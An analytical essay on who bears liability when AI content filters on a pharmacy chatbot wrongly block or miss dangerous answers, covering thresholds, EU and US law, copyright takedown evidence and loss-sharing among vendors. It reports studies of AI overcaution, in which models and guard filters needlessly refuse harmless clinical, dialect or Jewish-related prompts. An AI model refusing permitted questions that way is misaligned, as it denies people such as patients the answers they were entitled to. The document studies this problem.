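In the United States, Section 230(c)(2) protects many decisions to block content, which brings *b* close to zero. If a court also made the filter vendor pay in full for event A, the vendor would have a legal incentive to block anything with any risk, including most questions about painkillers. Hamdani described a similar problem in 2002, pointing out that immunity for removing material made it harder for subscribers to push their providers towards sensible filtering.

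Reducing the damages for misses wouldn't solve this. If *b* is zero, the threshold is zero for any positive *a*. A vendor that pays one dollar for a miss and nothing for a wrongful block still saves money by blocking.

If Section 230(c)(1) also protected the vendor against claims over misses, the vendor would be liable for neither error and would set its threshold to please its customers. The pharmacy might prefer a high threshold, because it loses sales when the filter blocks shoppers. If the vendor were immune for misses but had made a strict contractual promise about wrongful blocks, it would set the threshold even higher.

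Liability can also vary by type of harm. The EU's new product liability rules make a vendor pay for some bodily injuries but not for a rival shop's lost business. That gives the vendor a reason to set a lower threshold for blocking wrong drug doses than for blocking accusations of fraud, even if the accusations do more damage.

### Customers who can leave

In the formula, *a* and *b* are fixed, but competition can change them. If a filter blocks too many harmless questions, the pharmacy can switch vendors, and the risk of losing a customer raises *b*. The pharmacy could also pay for a less aggressive filter. In Hamdani's example, switching to the cautious tool is worth 20 to the website's owner and costs the host only 10, so both gain if she pays the host an amount between 10 and 20.

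Hamdani doubted that such bargains would happen often, because customers can't easily see how a provider filters. Microsoft's Hotmail blocked messages to certain websites for months before its users learned that the blocking was deliberate. Customers may also not care enough about filtering to leave over it. Few students chose a university for its internet access, and in a 2000 survey of 50 American universities, about a third had blocked the music-sharing service Napster. A provider known for light filtering may attract customers with something to hide, and a promise not to filter much could hurt it in court.

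The pharmacy is better placed than Hotmail's users were, because some filter vendors show customers what they block and why. But the pharmacy cares mainly about lost sales. It may never hear about the harm to the woman in event B, who guesses her dose after a refusal, so even a well-informed pharmacy might accept too many wrongful blocks.

A fee can bring a vendor's interests closer to its customer's. Auction sites earn a percentage of each sale, so they lose money when they remove a legal listing. Hamdani suggested combining such fees with lower penalties. He calculated that if the web host received 10 percent of the site's revenue, a penalty of no more than 200 per infringing photograph, instead of 1,000, would stop it from preferring the aggressive tool.

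But on his figures, a host facing a penalty of 200 would do better still by not checking at all. It would then break even, whereas with the cautious tool it would lose 11 per photograph, because it would pay the full cost of checking and receive only a tenth of the revenue. Raising the penalty enough to make checking worthwhile would make the aggressive tool attractive again. A shared fee can therefore correct the choice between tools without making anyone willing to pay for one.

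### Reasonable care, small vendors and better filters

Negligence law can keep a vendor from blocking too much even if wrongful blocks cost it nothing. If a court accepts a blocking threshold of 0.10 as reasonable, a vendor that uses it owes nothing for the remaining misses and gains nothing by lowering the threshold to block more. This works only if the vendor can predict what the court will accept. If the vendor thinks the court might demand 0.05, and extra blocks cost it nothing, it will probably choose 0.05.

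Hamdani thought a standard set by a regulator would give companies more certainty in the short run, but changes in technology could make it obsolete. A regulator would also struggle to set one numerical threshold for AI filters, because vendors use different scales. It would make more sense to require a particular result on a shared test.

Liability has less effect on a vendor that can't pay for the full loss. Suppose a miss still costs 900 but the vendor has only 300. It can pay at most a third of the loss. If it pays for wrongful blocks in full, its threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Insurance would help the injured customer, but it would restore the vendor's incentives only if the insurer charged more for weaker filters.

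A vendor can also spend money on a more accurate filter, which reduces both kinds of error. Suppose a leaflet check costs 20,000 a year and prevents 50,000 in total losses. A vendor that bears all the losses will buy it, but one that bears a tenth of them saves only 5,000 and won't. A vendor that bears a low but equal share of the losses from both kinds of error will therefore choose the right threshold for the filter it has, but has too little incentive to invest in a better one.

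Full liability can instead lead a company to spend too much on detection, because the company pays for every miss but may lose little when it blocks. For this reason, Hua and Spier conclude that a platform should sometimes bear only part of the loss.

Making a vendor pay for misses it couldn't have prevented can also discourage the use of a worthwhile filter. The filter in the earlier example misses 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 dangerous answers a year. It prevents harm of 855,000, but under strict liability its vendor would owe 45,000 for the misses and would have to add that to its price. A pharmacy that would otherwise be liable for all 1,000 answers would gladly pay the higher price, but one that owed nothing might cancel the filter and leave its customers with no protection.

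Spier and Van Loo reject the assumption that liability inevitably discourages useful services. Part of their argument is that platforms can profit from the activity of bad actors. That point applies poorly to a filter vendor, whose business is stopping harm, so the risk of discouraging a useful service deserves more weight for filters. Making the pharmacy liable as well would reduce that risk, because the pharmacy would then want a filter.

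Liability that depends on knowledge rewards a vendor for not looking for its own mistakes, which can also raise the threshold. If not looking cut *a* from 1 to 0.1 and the vendor still bore the full cost of wrongful blocks, the threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.53. Hamdani therefore recommended knowledge-based liability only alongside a rule that sets how much companies must monitor.

A vendor that avoids looking for its filter's misses also makes the filter worse, because nobody can calibrate its scores without checking how past messages turned out. Without that check, the vendor can't tell whether a score of 0.2 means a 20 percent risk or a 2 percent one. Kretschmer and colleagues note that a company can't classify its errors unless it knows at least roughly what the right answers were.

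### Several layers, one loss

When several companies could prevent the same harm, each may leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. Suppose dosing errors at the pharmacy will cause losses of 100, and either the model provider or the filter vendor could run a check that costs 60 and would reduce those losses by 90. If one of them bore the whole loss, it would pay for the check because it would save 90. If they split the loss equally, each would save only 45, so neither would pay for the check, although together they would be 30 better off with it.

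The two companies could agree to split the cost, but at the pharmacy they may have no contract with each other, and the router may choose a different model for the next question. Negligence law offers another solution. If a court would hold the model provider liable for the whole loss because it failed to run the check, the provider would pay 60 for the check to avoid a loss of 90.

Even without free riding, a second check may not be worth its price if the model provider already catches almost every wrong dose. Extra filters also block more harmless messages. Suppose two filters each catch 80 percent of dangerous messages and wrongly block 2 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. Together they catch 96 percent of the dangerous messages but block almost 4 percent of the harmless ones. If both filters use the same underlying model, their errors will overlap, and the second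 will add less protection than in this example.

The layers can also depend on one another. *Multiple Gatekeepers* studies this problem in American securities law, where several firms may each be able to prevent the same fraud. It compares these firms to people who jointly cause an injury, finds gaps where the work is split between firms, and proposes reforms that would make them cooperate. At the pharmacy, if the router passed on the name of the model it chose and that model's record on medical questions, the filter could check answers from the cheap model more strictly. But if only the filter vendor is liable for wrong doses, the router vendor has little reason to build that feature.

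### Regulating one company in the chain

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to examine what happens when a safety rule applies to only one company in an AI value chain. In the game, a developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share revenue, the developer decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

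In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table below applies their formulas to companies that share revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
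| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the developer invests because the specialist won't make up the whole shortfall if the developer doesn't. If regulation requires the specialist to reach at least 0.38 even when the developer does nothing, the developer stops investing and still collects half the revenue. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38, although the specialist works harder and obeys the rule. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect all ingredients but puts no duties on suppliers, who might then relax their quality controls.

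With an equal split, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer still earns more by investing. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A minimum above 0.50, the level the companies would have reached without regulation, raises safety as long as both stay in business. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this simple version, there is always some weak rule for the specialist that lowers safety, unless one company takes all the revenue. The larger the developer's share, the wider the range of rules that lower safety.

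Rules for both companies can leave everyone better off. In the last row, final safety doubles and both profits rise. The companies couldn't reach this result through informal promises, because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by doing less than it promised, but regulation makes both promises credible. In a more complex example with three specialists, a rule for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three applications, while a rule for the developer alone raised it slightly in all three. In 49,686 simulated games where the companies chose both safety and performance, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist could also backfire.

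The model leaves out courts, injured customers and wrongful blocks, and it assumes that both companies obey the minimum. A liability rule might work differently. If the pharmacy had to pay for every overdose, it would have a reason to pay more for a safer AI model, which would reward the model provider for investing in safety. But the pharmacy would have to be able to tell which AI models are safer, and a router that changes the model from one question to the next makes that harder.

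The result also holds only if the specialist can replace whatever safety the developer leaves out. California's companion chatbot law, for example, requires a suicide protocol from operators but not from model providers. A provider might reasonably relax its own crisis responses if it expected every operator to add a filter that detected the same messages. It would have less reason to do so if only a few of its customers had to use one.

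Wrong doses are different, because a filter that screens for hate and violence can't replace a model that gives the right dose. If the model provider cut back its medical testing because the pharmacy had bought such a filter, the pharmacy could comply with every rule requiring a filter and still give its customers more wrong answers than before.

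## How much harmless use is blocked, and who can complain

A filter that stops many harmless messages may be inaccurate, set too strictly or doing what its customer asked for. People call all three over-blocking, although each needs a different remedy.

In event B, the filter gave a harmless dosing question a score of 0.7. That is a classifier error, and the vendor needs a better filter or more context to fix it. If the filter instead correctly gives the question a 2 percent chance of being harmful, but the vendor blocks everything above 1 percent because it fears lawsuits over harmful questions that get through, the threshold is too low. The pharmacy might also tell the vendor to block every question about abortion pills, including lawful ones. A filter that blocks such a question is working as the pharmacy requested, so the customer's dispute is with the pharmacy's policy.

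A filter may block harmless use because its threshold is too low, because its classifier makes errors, or because its policy forbids lawful content. Only the low threshold is over-blocking in the strict sense of causing more wrongful blocks than would minimise total harm. Even a well-set filter makes some classifier errors, and a policy against lawful content can be reasonable. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, doesn't need to discuss football. Published error rates often mix the three, because researchers usually count an error when a filter stops a prompt they labelled harmless, even if the vendor meant to forbid the topic.

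### Why most blocks can be mistakes

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it blocks, and its precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. A filter can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1 percent are harmful. It catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest.

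| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Let through | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The false-positive rate is only 2 percent, but just 950 of the 20,930 blocks are correct, a precision of 4.5 percent. Precision is this low because harmful messages are so rare, as in the earlier self-harm example. If the vendor tested the same filter on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, the filter would make 950 correct blocks and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 98 percent. A buyer who saw only that test would be badly misled about what would happen to real customers.

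The filter wrongly blocks about 21 harmless messages for every harmful one it stops. It can still be worth having, but only if letting a harmful message through does more than about 21 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

### What copyright notices did to lawful content

The longest record of wrongful removals comes from copyright. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a host from liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner sends a notice. A host risks damages of up to $150,000 per work if it wrongly keeps material up, but very little if it wrongly takes material down.

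Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices. Most of the services said they removed material when they were unsure about a claim, to avoid liability. Four reported granting every request. One service with a careful review board described each decision to reject a notice as "betting the company".

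The researchers also checked a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand. The sample came from 108 million requests that companies had passed to Lumen, a public archive, between May and October 2013. About one request in 25 targeted material that plainly wasn't the copyrighted work. In total, 28.4 percent raised some doubt, such as a poorly identified work or a possible case of fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70.2 percent raised some doubt. One sender accounted for over half of that sample, and excluding that sender's requests lowered the share to 36.8 percent.

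A doubtful request doesn't always lead to a wrongful removal, because the host may refuse it or the claim may turn out to be valid. More than 99 percent of the archived requests went to Google, so the percentages may not hold for other companies. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* criticizes the study for this skew and for taking Google's money. Urban and colleagues had disclosed both, and said that Google had no say in the work. They may have undercounted the errors, because they gave senders the benefit of the doubt whenever the disputed page had disappeared.

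Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018), in *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement*, came closer to counting wrongful removals. They examined 9,890 requests asking Google to remove links to Israeli websites. Two thirds had nothing to do with copyright, and many of those were about inaccurate or defamatory statements. About 10 percent of the removals were questionable. Their data came from the same archive and the same six months as the American sample, so the two studies support each other less than they seem to.

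Other researchers tested hosts by sending them false complaints. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom put a text from 1871 on the servers of ten internet providers. The page gave the date and stated that the text was in the public domain. Posing as a legal adviser, the group then claimed the copyright from a free Hotmail account. Nas (2004) reports in *The Multatuli Project* that seven providers took the text down, one of them within three hours. Only one provider showed any sign of having read the page. Another refused because it couldn't verify the sender, and a third left the text up because it never dealt with the complaint. One provider also sent the complainant its customer's home details without being asked.

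The volume has since grown much larger. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, Google Search processed 5 billion removal requests in 2025 and removed over 2.7 billion links. If 1 percent of those removals were wrong, that would be over 27 million links.

### Was liability the cause?

These studies fit the theory that hosts remove too much when they are liable only for leaving material up, but they don't prove it. All ten Dutch providers operated under the same law, so the test had no comparison group. The seven that removed the page may have feared a lawsuit, or may have found deleting it less work than reading it.

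Nas also describes an earlier Oxford experiment that compared legal systems. Researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century book *On Liberty* with one British and one American provider, then complained on behalf of an invented foundation. The British provider removed it within a day. The American provider asked for a declaration of good faith, which US law requires, and the researchers stopped there. This suggests that a small formality can deter false claims, but two companies are far too few to show that the law caused the difference.

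The interviews are better evidence of motive, because the services gave liability as their reason. But the services also wanted to keep their legal protection, so they had some incentive to blame the threat of damages. The Israeli data offer another hint. People may have sent defamation complaints through the copyright form because it was the most likely to get a link removed, or because they had no better form to use, since Google's separate procedure for privacy requests was for Europeans.

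A convincing test of whether liability causes wrongful removals would send the same complaint to similar hosts, some liable and some immune, or track removals before and after a change in the law. The evidence linking liability to wrongful blocks is even weaker for AI filters. Courts don't seem to have made any filter vendor pay damages for failing to block something harmful, so such awards can't explain the wrongful blocks that researchers measure today. The expectation of lawsuits might explain some of them, but so might classifier errors and customers' worries about their reputation.

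### How often AI filters stop harmless messages

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the figures closest to the pharmacy's situation, from giving four filters 1,000 harmless clinical questions. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested Llama Guard on 1,805 harmless prompts from several sources. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a new filter, is unusual in using real harmless traffic. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) compared filters on groups of AI agents debating ordinary problems in maths, science, coding and other subjects.

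| Filter | Harmless material | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Clinical questions | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma | Clinical questions | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian | Clinical questions | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Clinical questions | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | Mixed prompts | 1.8% |
| PGuard, several versions | Real users' text messages | 3.7–5.1% |
| PGuard, several versions | Real text answers | 2.3–2.8% |
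| General-purpose model told to act as judge | Ordinary problems, six sets | 17–54% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Ordinary problems, six sets | 0% |

The 2 percent in the earlier example is therefore realistic, though it may be too low for medical questions. At Llama Guard 3's rate, 740 of every 10,000 ordinary clinical questions would get no answer. Clinical questions often mention drugs, doses and injuries, so a filter trained to detect danger is more likely to block them by mistake.

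A low rate of wrongful blocking can also mean that a filter blocks too little. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly blocked almost nothing in the medical test, but it caught only 46.0 percent of the harmful questions. The pharmacy would learn very little from either number alone.

The general-purpose judge did worst by far. On the coding problems, it stopped 51 percent of harmless debates, which cut the agents' accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. A deployer that saves money by using an ordinary chatbot model to monitor another may therefore lose much of the service it pays for, although a different model or better instructions might do less damage.

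All these numbers depend heavily on the test material. The PGuard results are probably the best guide to everyday use, but they come from the filter's developers and cover one collection of traffic. The same filter blocked 0.1 to 0.6 percent of harmless queries that included images.

### When the model refuses

A blocked message and a model's own refusal are much the same to a customer, so *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts them together. In its experiment, the model left 8 of 100 harmless prompts unanswered with no effective safeguard in place. The total was 26 with a guard model added and 39 with a standing instruction that encouraged refusal, although the instruction itself blocked nothing.

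Researchers began measuring needless refusals in 2023 with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a much larger set of borderline prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with publicly available weights on OR-Bench and found needless refusal rates from 0.26 to 40.70 percent. These rates were almost unrelated to how often the models complied with harmful requests. The model that refused most still gave harmful answers to 11.70 percent of the toxic prompts, so a vendor or model provider can't treat frequent refusals as proof of caution.

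Newer models refuse few of the harmless prompts in XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of them. The models refused 6.2 to 32.8 percent of the prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench and 15.2 to 45.2 percent of those in a newer set called FalseReject. These sets contain prompts chosen because models find them difficult, so the refusal rates are far higher than an ordinary user would meet.

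The screening also separated refusals written by the model from blocks by the provider's filter. For Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked 517 of the 5,914 prompts labelled harmless, or nearly 9 percent. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, the filter blocked 17.4 percent and the model refused another 6.2 percent. Anyone who counted only missing answers would have blamed the model for a problem caused mostly by the filter. The other models had far fewer filter blocks or none.

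The researchers could tell the two apart because the provider's system returned a code with each block. The pharmacy would also receive a code, but its customer wouldn't, so she wouldn't know whether to complain about the pharmacy's rules, the vendor's filter, the provider's filter or the model.

### Who gets blocked more often

An average error rate can hide large differences between users. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a model to rewrite 2,400 harmless image requests in five English dialects. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.58 percent of the requests in standard American English, 32.37 percent in African American English and 43.75 percent in Chicano English. One description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English.

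The filter's error rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite kind of error, missing more harmful requests in African American and Jamaican English. A model wrote the dialect prompts, and real speakers may write differently, although Kim and colleagues translated the prompts back and found that they had kept their meaning. They also found that training the filter on equal amounts of each dialect was a fairly simple remedy.

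Accuracy also varies by language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on messages that use similar words for harmful and harmless purposes. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for a vendor, Tuteliq, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

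A low false-positive rate can make a filter seem fair to speakers of a language it handles poorly. Such a filter may flag hardly anything in that language, so it wrongly blocks little but also gives those speakers little protection. A comparison between languages therefore needs to count missed harmful content as well as wrongful blocks.

The subject of a message can also trigger a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people, compared with 8.61 percent of harmless prompts overall. An earlier version of Llama refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage.

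A contract that limits errors could leave these gaps in place. Suppose the vendor promises the pharmacy a wrongful-block rate below 5 percent. If 5 percent of harmless messages are in a dialect with a wrongful-block rate of 32 percent, and the rest have a rate of 3.5 percent, the average is 4.9 percent. The vendor would keep its promise even though almost a third of the harmless questions in that dialect went unanswered.

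### Does anyone owe the customer a reason?

The EU's DSA has detailed rules on explaining and reviewing decisions like the refusal in event B, but they depend on the type of service.

| DSA rule | What the company must do | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Describe its restrictions in its terms, including any use of algorithms, and apply them with care and in proportion | All intermediaries |
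| Article 15 | Publish yearly figures on moderation, including error rates for automated tools | All intermediaries except small ones |
| Article 17 | Give the affected user specific reasons, disclose automation and explain how to challenge the decision | Hosts |
| Article 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months and involve qualified staff in deciding them | Online platforms except small ones |
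| Article 21 | Tell users about certified outside bodies for settling disputes, whose decisions aren't binding | Online platforms except small ones |

An online platform is a host that also spreads its users' information to the public, such as a social network or marketplace. The pharmacy's chatbot answers people in private, so Articles 20 and 21 almost certainly don't cover it. If it stores customers' conversations for them, it might be a host, and the customer could then try to rely on Article 17. She would have to argue that refusing one answer was a partial suspension of the service, one of the restrictions the article lists, and that argument seems weak.

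The customer has an even weaker claim against the filter vendor. The vendor's user is the pharmacy, so any reasons the vendor owed under Article 17 would go to the pharmacy. If the vendor's proxy filter counts as a conduit, the vendor owes no individual reasons. It must describe its restrictions in its terms, but the customer has never agreed to those terms and probably couldn't find them.

The GDPR may help in more serious cases. It restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Where it allows such decisions, she can often demand that a human review them. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could itself be such a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. A filter vendor that returns only a score may therefore still fall under the rule. One refused question about painkillers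 is much less significant than a refused loan, but a patient whom a filter locked out of her prescription account would have a much stronger case.

The United States has no general right to an explanation for a blocked message. Copyright law lets users contest a removal by sending the host a counter-notice, after which the host normally waits ten to fourteen business days before restoring the material. Users hardly ever send one. Only one of the companies that Urban and colleagues questioned received more than a handful a year, and Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren found none in their sample. Services said that users found the legal language frightening and didn't want to give their names and addresses to a large company's lawyers. Lawsuits over blocking have tended to come from companies such as Enigma, which had lost sales and could afford to sue.

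An appeal would be of little use to the customer in event B anyway, because she needs to know the dose today. The pharmacy is best placed to help her, since it deals with her directly and employs people who know the answer. But the vendor would still need to hear about the mistake, or the next customer would get the same refusal. A low number of complaints wouldn't show that the filter worked well, because people rarely contest removals even when the law provides a form for it. The vendor would have to check a sample of its own blocks to find out.

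### Can the user simply ask elsewhere?

A refused answer often matters less than a deleted post, which is a fair reason for the law to give stronger rights to people whose posts are deleted. When a platform deletes a post, the author loses her audience and everyone else loses the chance to read it. A customer who is refused an answer can often ask another chatbot, a search engine or a pharmacist.

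Nas considered the same defence from Dutch providers, who might have said that a customer could move a deleted page to another host. Nas replied that having other companies to choose from doesn't excuse any of them from respecting people's rights. That standard is rather demanding for a pharmacy chatbot, which has no general duty to answer every question. A more practical objection to the defence is that the other services may use the same filter.

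Suppose two pharmacies use different filters, each of which wrongly blocks 7.4 percent of clinical questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. A customer who tries both will fail to get an answer only about 0.5 percent of the time. If both pharmacies use the same filter with the same settings, she will fail 7.4 percent of the time, because the second pharmacy will block the same questions as the first. Different filters will usually fall somewhere in between, since more than one of them is likely to block an awkward question about overdoses.

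Sharing filters is already common. Cloudflare's filter runs on Llama Guard 3, which other companies can also install. A model provider's own filter can affect many products built on its model, so a customer who switches chatbots may encounter the same filter under a different brand. If she speaks a dialect, filters from unrelated vendors could also misclassify what she writes because they were all trained on too few examples of that dialect.

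When several companies use the same filter, a mistake in it affects all their customers, and so does a correction, but somebody has to know whom to ask for one. Britain had a clear example before AI filters existed. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, which keeps a list of web pages showing child sexual abuse, added a Wikipedia article because of the album cover it displayed. Several of the country's largest internet providers used the list, so their customers lost the article's text as well as the picture, and many couldn't edit Wikipedia at all. Switching from one of these providers to another wouldn't have helped. The foundation reversed its decision four days later, after considerable publicity, and the page came back for all of them.

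American credit law addresses that problem by requiring a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report to name the agency that supplied it, so that the applicant can dispute an error with the agency before the next lender buys the same report. The pharmacy has no comparable duty to tell its customer whose filter blocked her question.

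## Dividing a loss among several responsible companies

Suppose a court finds four companies at fault for the overdose in event A. The model provider never tested its cheap model on doses. The router's operator promised to keep medical questions away from untested models, but didn't. The filter vendor knew that its filter missed decimal errors and told nobody. The pharmacy chose the low-cost setting and stopped paying a pharmacist to check the answers. The customer's loss is 100,000, and the court must decide which of these failures caused it and how much each company should pay.

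### When any layer could have stopped the harm

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which a defendant's carelessness is a cause of the harm if proper care would have prevented it. A harm can have more than one such cause. If each of the four companies could have prevented the overdose on its own by doing its job, all four failures pass the test. The test doesn't help much with dividing the loss, because it doesn't distinguish between a router that made a wrong answer somewhat more likely and a filter that let the answer through.

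The test can also clear everybody, even when the customer ends up in hospital. Suppose the vendor supplies only a score and carelessly gives the overdose answer 0.15, while a bug in the pharmacy's own code makes it ignore every score. The vendor can correctly say that the pharmacy would have ignored an accurate score too. The pharmacy can correctly say that, even without the bug, its code would have let through an answer scoring 0.15.

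An Alabama case about a rental car, *Saunders System v. Adams* (1928), raised the same problem. The car had bad brakes, but the driver may never have tried to use them. The court accepted that the rental company wasn't liable if he hadn't. Courts have been more generous to claimants when two careless people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Many American courts treat both fires as causes if either alone would have destroyed the house. The pharmacy's customer would argue that either company's failure was likewise enough to defeat the safeguard. The fire rule seems better, since otherwise each company would escape liability because the other was careless too.

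### Two filters that fail on the same messages

Causation is harder to prove when a second safeguard might also have failed. Suppose the pharmacy pays for two filters, each of which misses 10 percent of dangerous answers. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of dangerous answers (10 percent of 10 percent) will get past both. If they always miss the same answers, 10 percent will get past both, the same as with one filter.

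Most pairs of filters fall in between. If each misses a share *p* of dangerous answers and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The table applies the formula to 1,000 dangerous answers, of which the first filter misses 100.

| Correlation | Both filters miss | Caught by the second filter, out of the first's 100 misses |
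|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

Suppose the second vendor had carelessly let its service go offline when the overdose answer went through. If the correlation between the two filters' failures is 0.3, the second filter would have had a 63 percent chance of saving the customer, which meets the more-likely-than-not standard. If the correlation is 0.6, the chance is only 36 percent, and she would probably lose. The result changes at a correlation of about 0.44. The pharmacy probably didn't ask about the correlation when it bought the filters.

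The correlation also depends on the type of harm. Two general filters may make quite different mistakes about hate speech, but if neither checks numbers, both will miss almost every misplaced decimal point. An average over all harmful messages would make the second filter look much more useful in event A than it was.

### Joint, several and contribution

Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole loss from any one of the liable companies. Under several liability, each company owes her only its own share. Contribution is the right of a company that has paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others.

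Suppose the court assigns 40 percent of the responsibility to the pharmacy, 30 percent to the filter vendor, 20 percent to the router's operator and 10 percent to the model provider. The router's operator is insolvent and has no insurance, and the law doesn't redistribute its share. The filter vendor's contract caps what it owes the pharmacy at 5,000.

Under joint and several liability, the customer collects 100,000 from the pharmacy, the only company she has heard of. The pharmacy then recovers 5,000 from the vendor and 10,000 from the model provider, and bears the remaining 85,000. Under several liability, she collects 40,000, 30,000 and 10,000 from the three solvent companies, for a total of 80,000. The vendor's cap doesn't limit what she collects because she never agreed to it.

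| Who bears the loss | Joint and several | Several |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 85,000 | 40,000 |
| Filter vendor | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Router's operator | 0 | 0 |
| Model provider | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Customer | 0 | 20,000 |

When one responsible company is insolvent, joint and several liability makes the other defendants cover its share, while several liability leaves the person in hospital without that money. Of the extra 45,000 that the pharmacy bears, only 20,000 is due to insolvency. The other 25,000 is due to the liability cap the pharmacy accepted when it bought the filter.

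The result also depends on whom the customer sues. If she collected everything from the filter vendor, the vendor could recover 40,000 from the pharmacy and 10,000 from the model provider, and would bear the remaining 50,000. The cap wouldn't reduce that amount, because it limits only what the vendor owes the pharmacy. Some legal systems would instead divide the insolvent company's 20,000 among the other three in proportion to their shares, adding 10,000 to the pharmacy's share, 7,500 to the vendor's and 2,500 to the model provider's.

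American states differ widely. Florida mostly uses several liability in negligence cases. California generally uses joint and several liability for economic losses, such as medical bills, and several liability for pain and suffering. If the customer's loss were 60,000 in medical bills and 40,000 in pain and suffering, she would collect 92,000 under California's rule, losing only the router company's 20 percent share of the 40,000.

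Several liability also gives each defendant a reason to blame companies that aren't in court. In some states a jury can assign a share of the loss to an absent company, and the customer then has to find and sue that company to recover that share. She may not know that a router exists until the pharmacy's lawyer blames it.

A statutory immunity can have the same effect as a very low cap. Contribution usually requires the other company to be liable to the injured person. If Section 230 defeated the customer's claim against the filter vendor, the pharmacy would normally have no contribution claim against the vendor either, and would have to rely on their contract.

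### The Product Liability Directive's rules

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If a defective filter made the chatbot defective, the customer can claim her full loss from either the pharmacy, which counts as the chatbot's manufacturer, or the filter's vendor. But a company must be liable under the Directive, so she can't use it to collect from the operator of a router that worked as designed and wasn't defective.

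A company can't pay her less because someone else also contributed to the harm. If a hacker had tampered with a chatbot that was defective because of weak security, the pharmacy would still owe her the full amount. But a court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, and the pharmacy would probably argue that she should have followed the leaflet in the box instead of the chatbot.

A contract also cannot limit or exclude her rights under the Directive, so a €50 cap on damages in the chatbot's terms would not affect a claim under it. The Directive also bars national laws from capping damages. These rules protect only the injured person. A company that has compensated her can pursue the other liable companies, but national law governs that claim, so the vendor's 5,000 cap may still bind the pharmacy.

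The Directive lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to seek recourse from a small software maker whose software it builds into its product. The software maker must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, which broadly means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Partner and linked companies count towards those limits, so a large group can't qualify by selling its filter through a tiny subsidiary.

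If the filter vendor qualified and the pharmacy had signed such a waiver, the pharmacy would recover nothing from the vendor and would bear 90,000 in the worked case. The customer could still sue the vendor directly. The European Union explains in the Directive's preamble that the rule is meant to support innovation by small firms, and that the product's manufacturer is liable for the component anyway. The rule makes sense when a start-up sells to a large pharmacy chain, but it could be harsh on a small pharmacy, which doesn't get the same protection.

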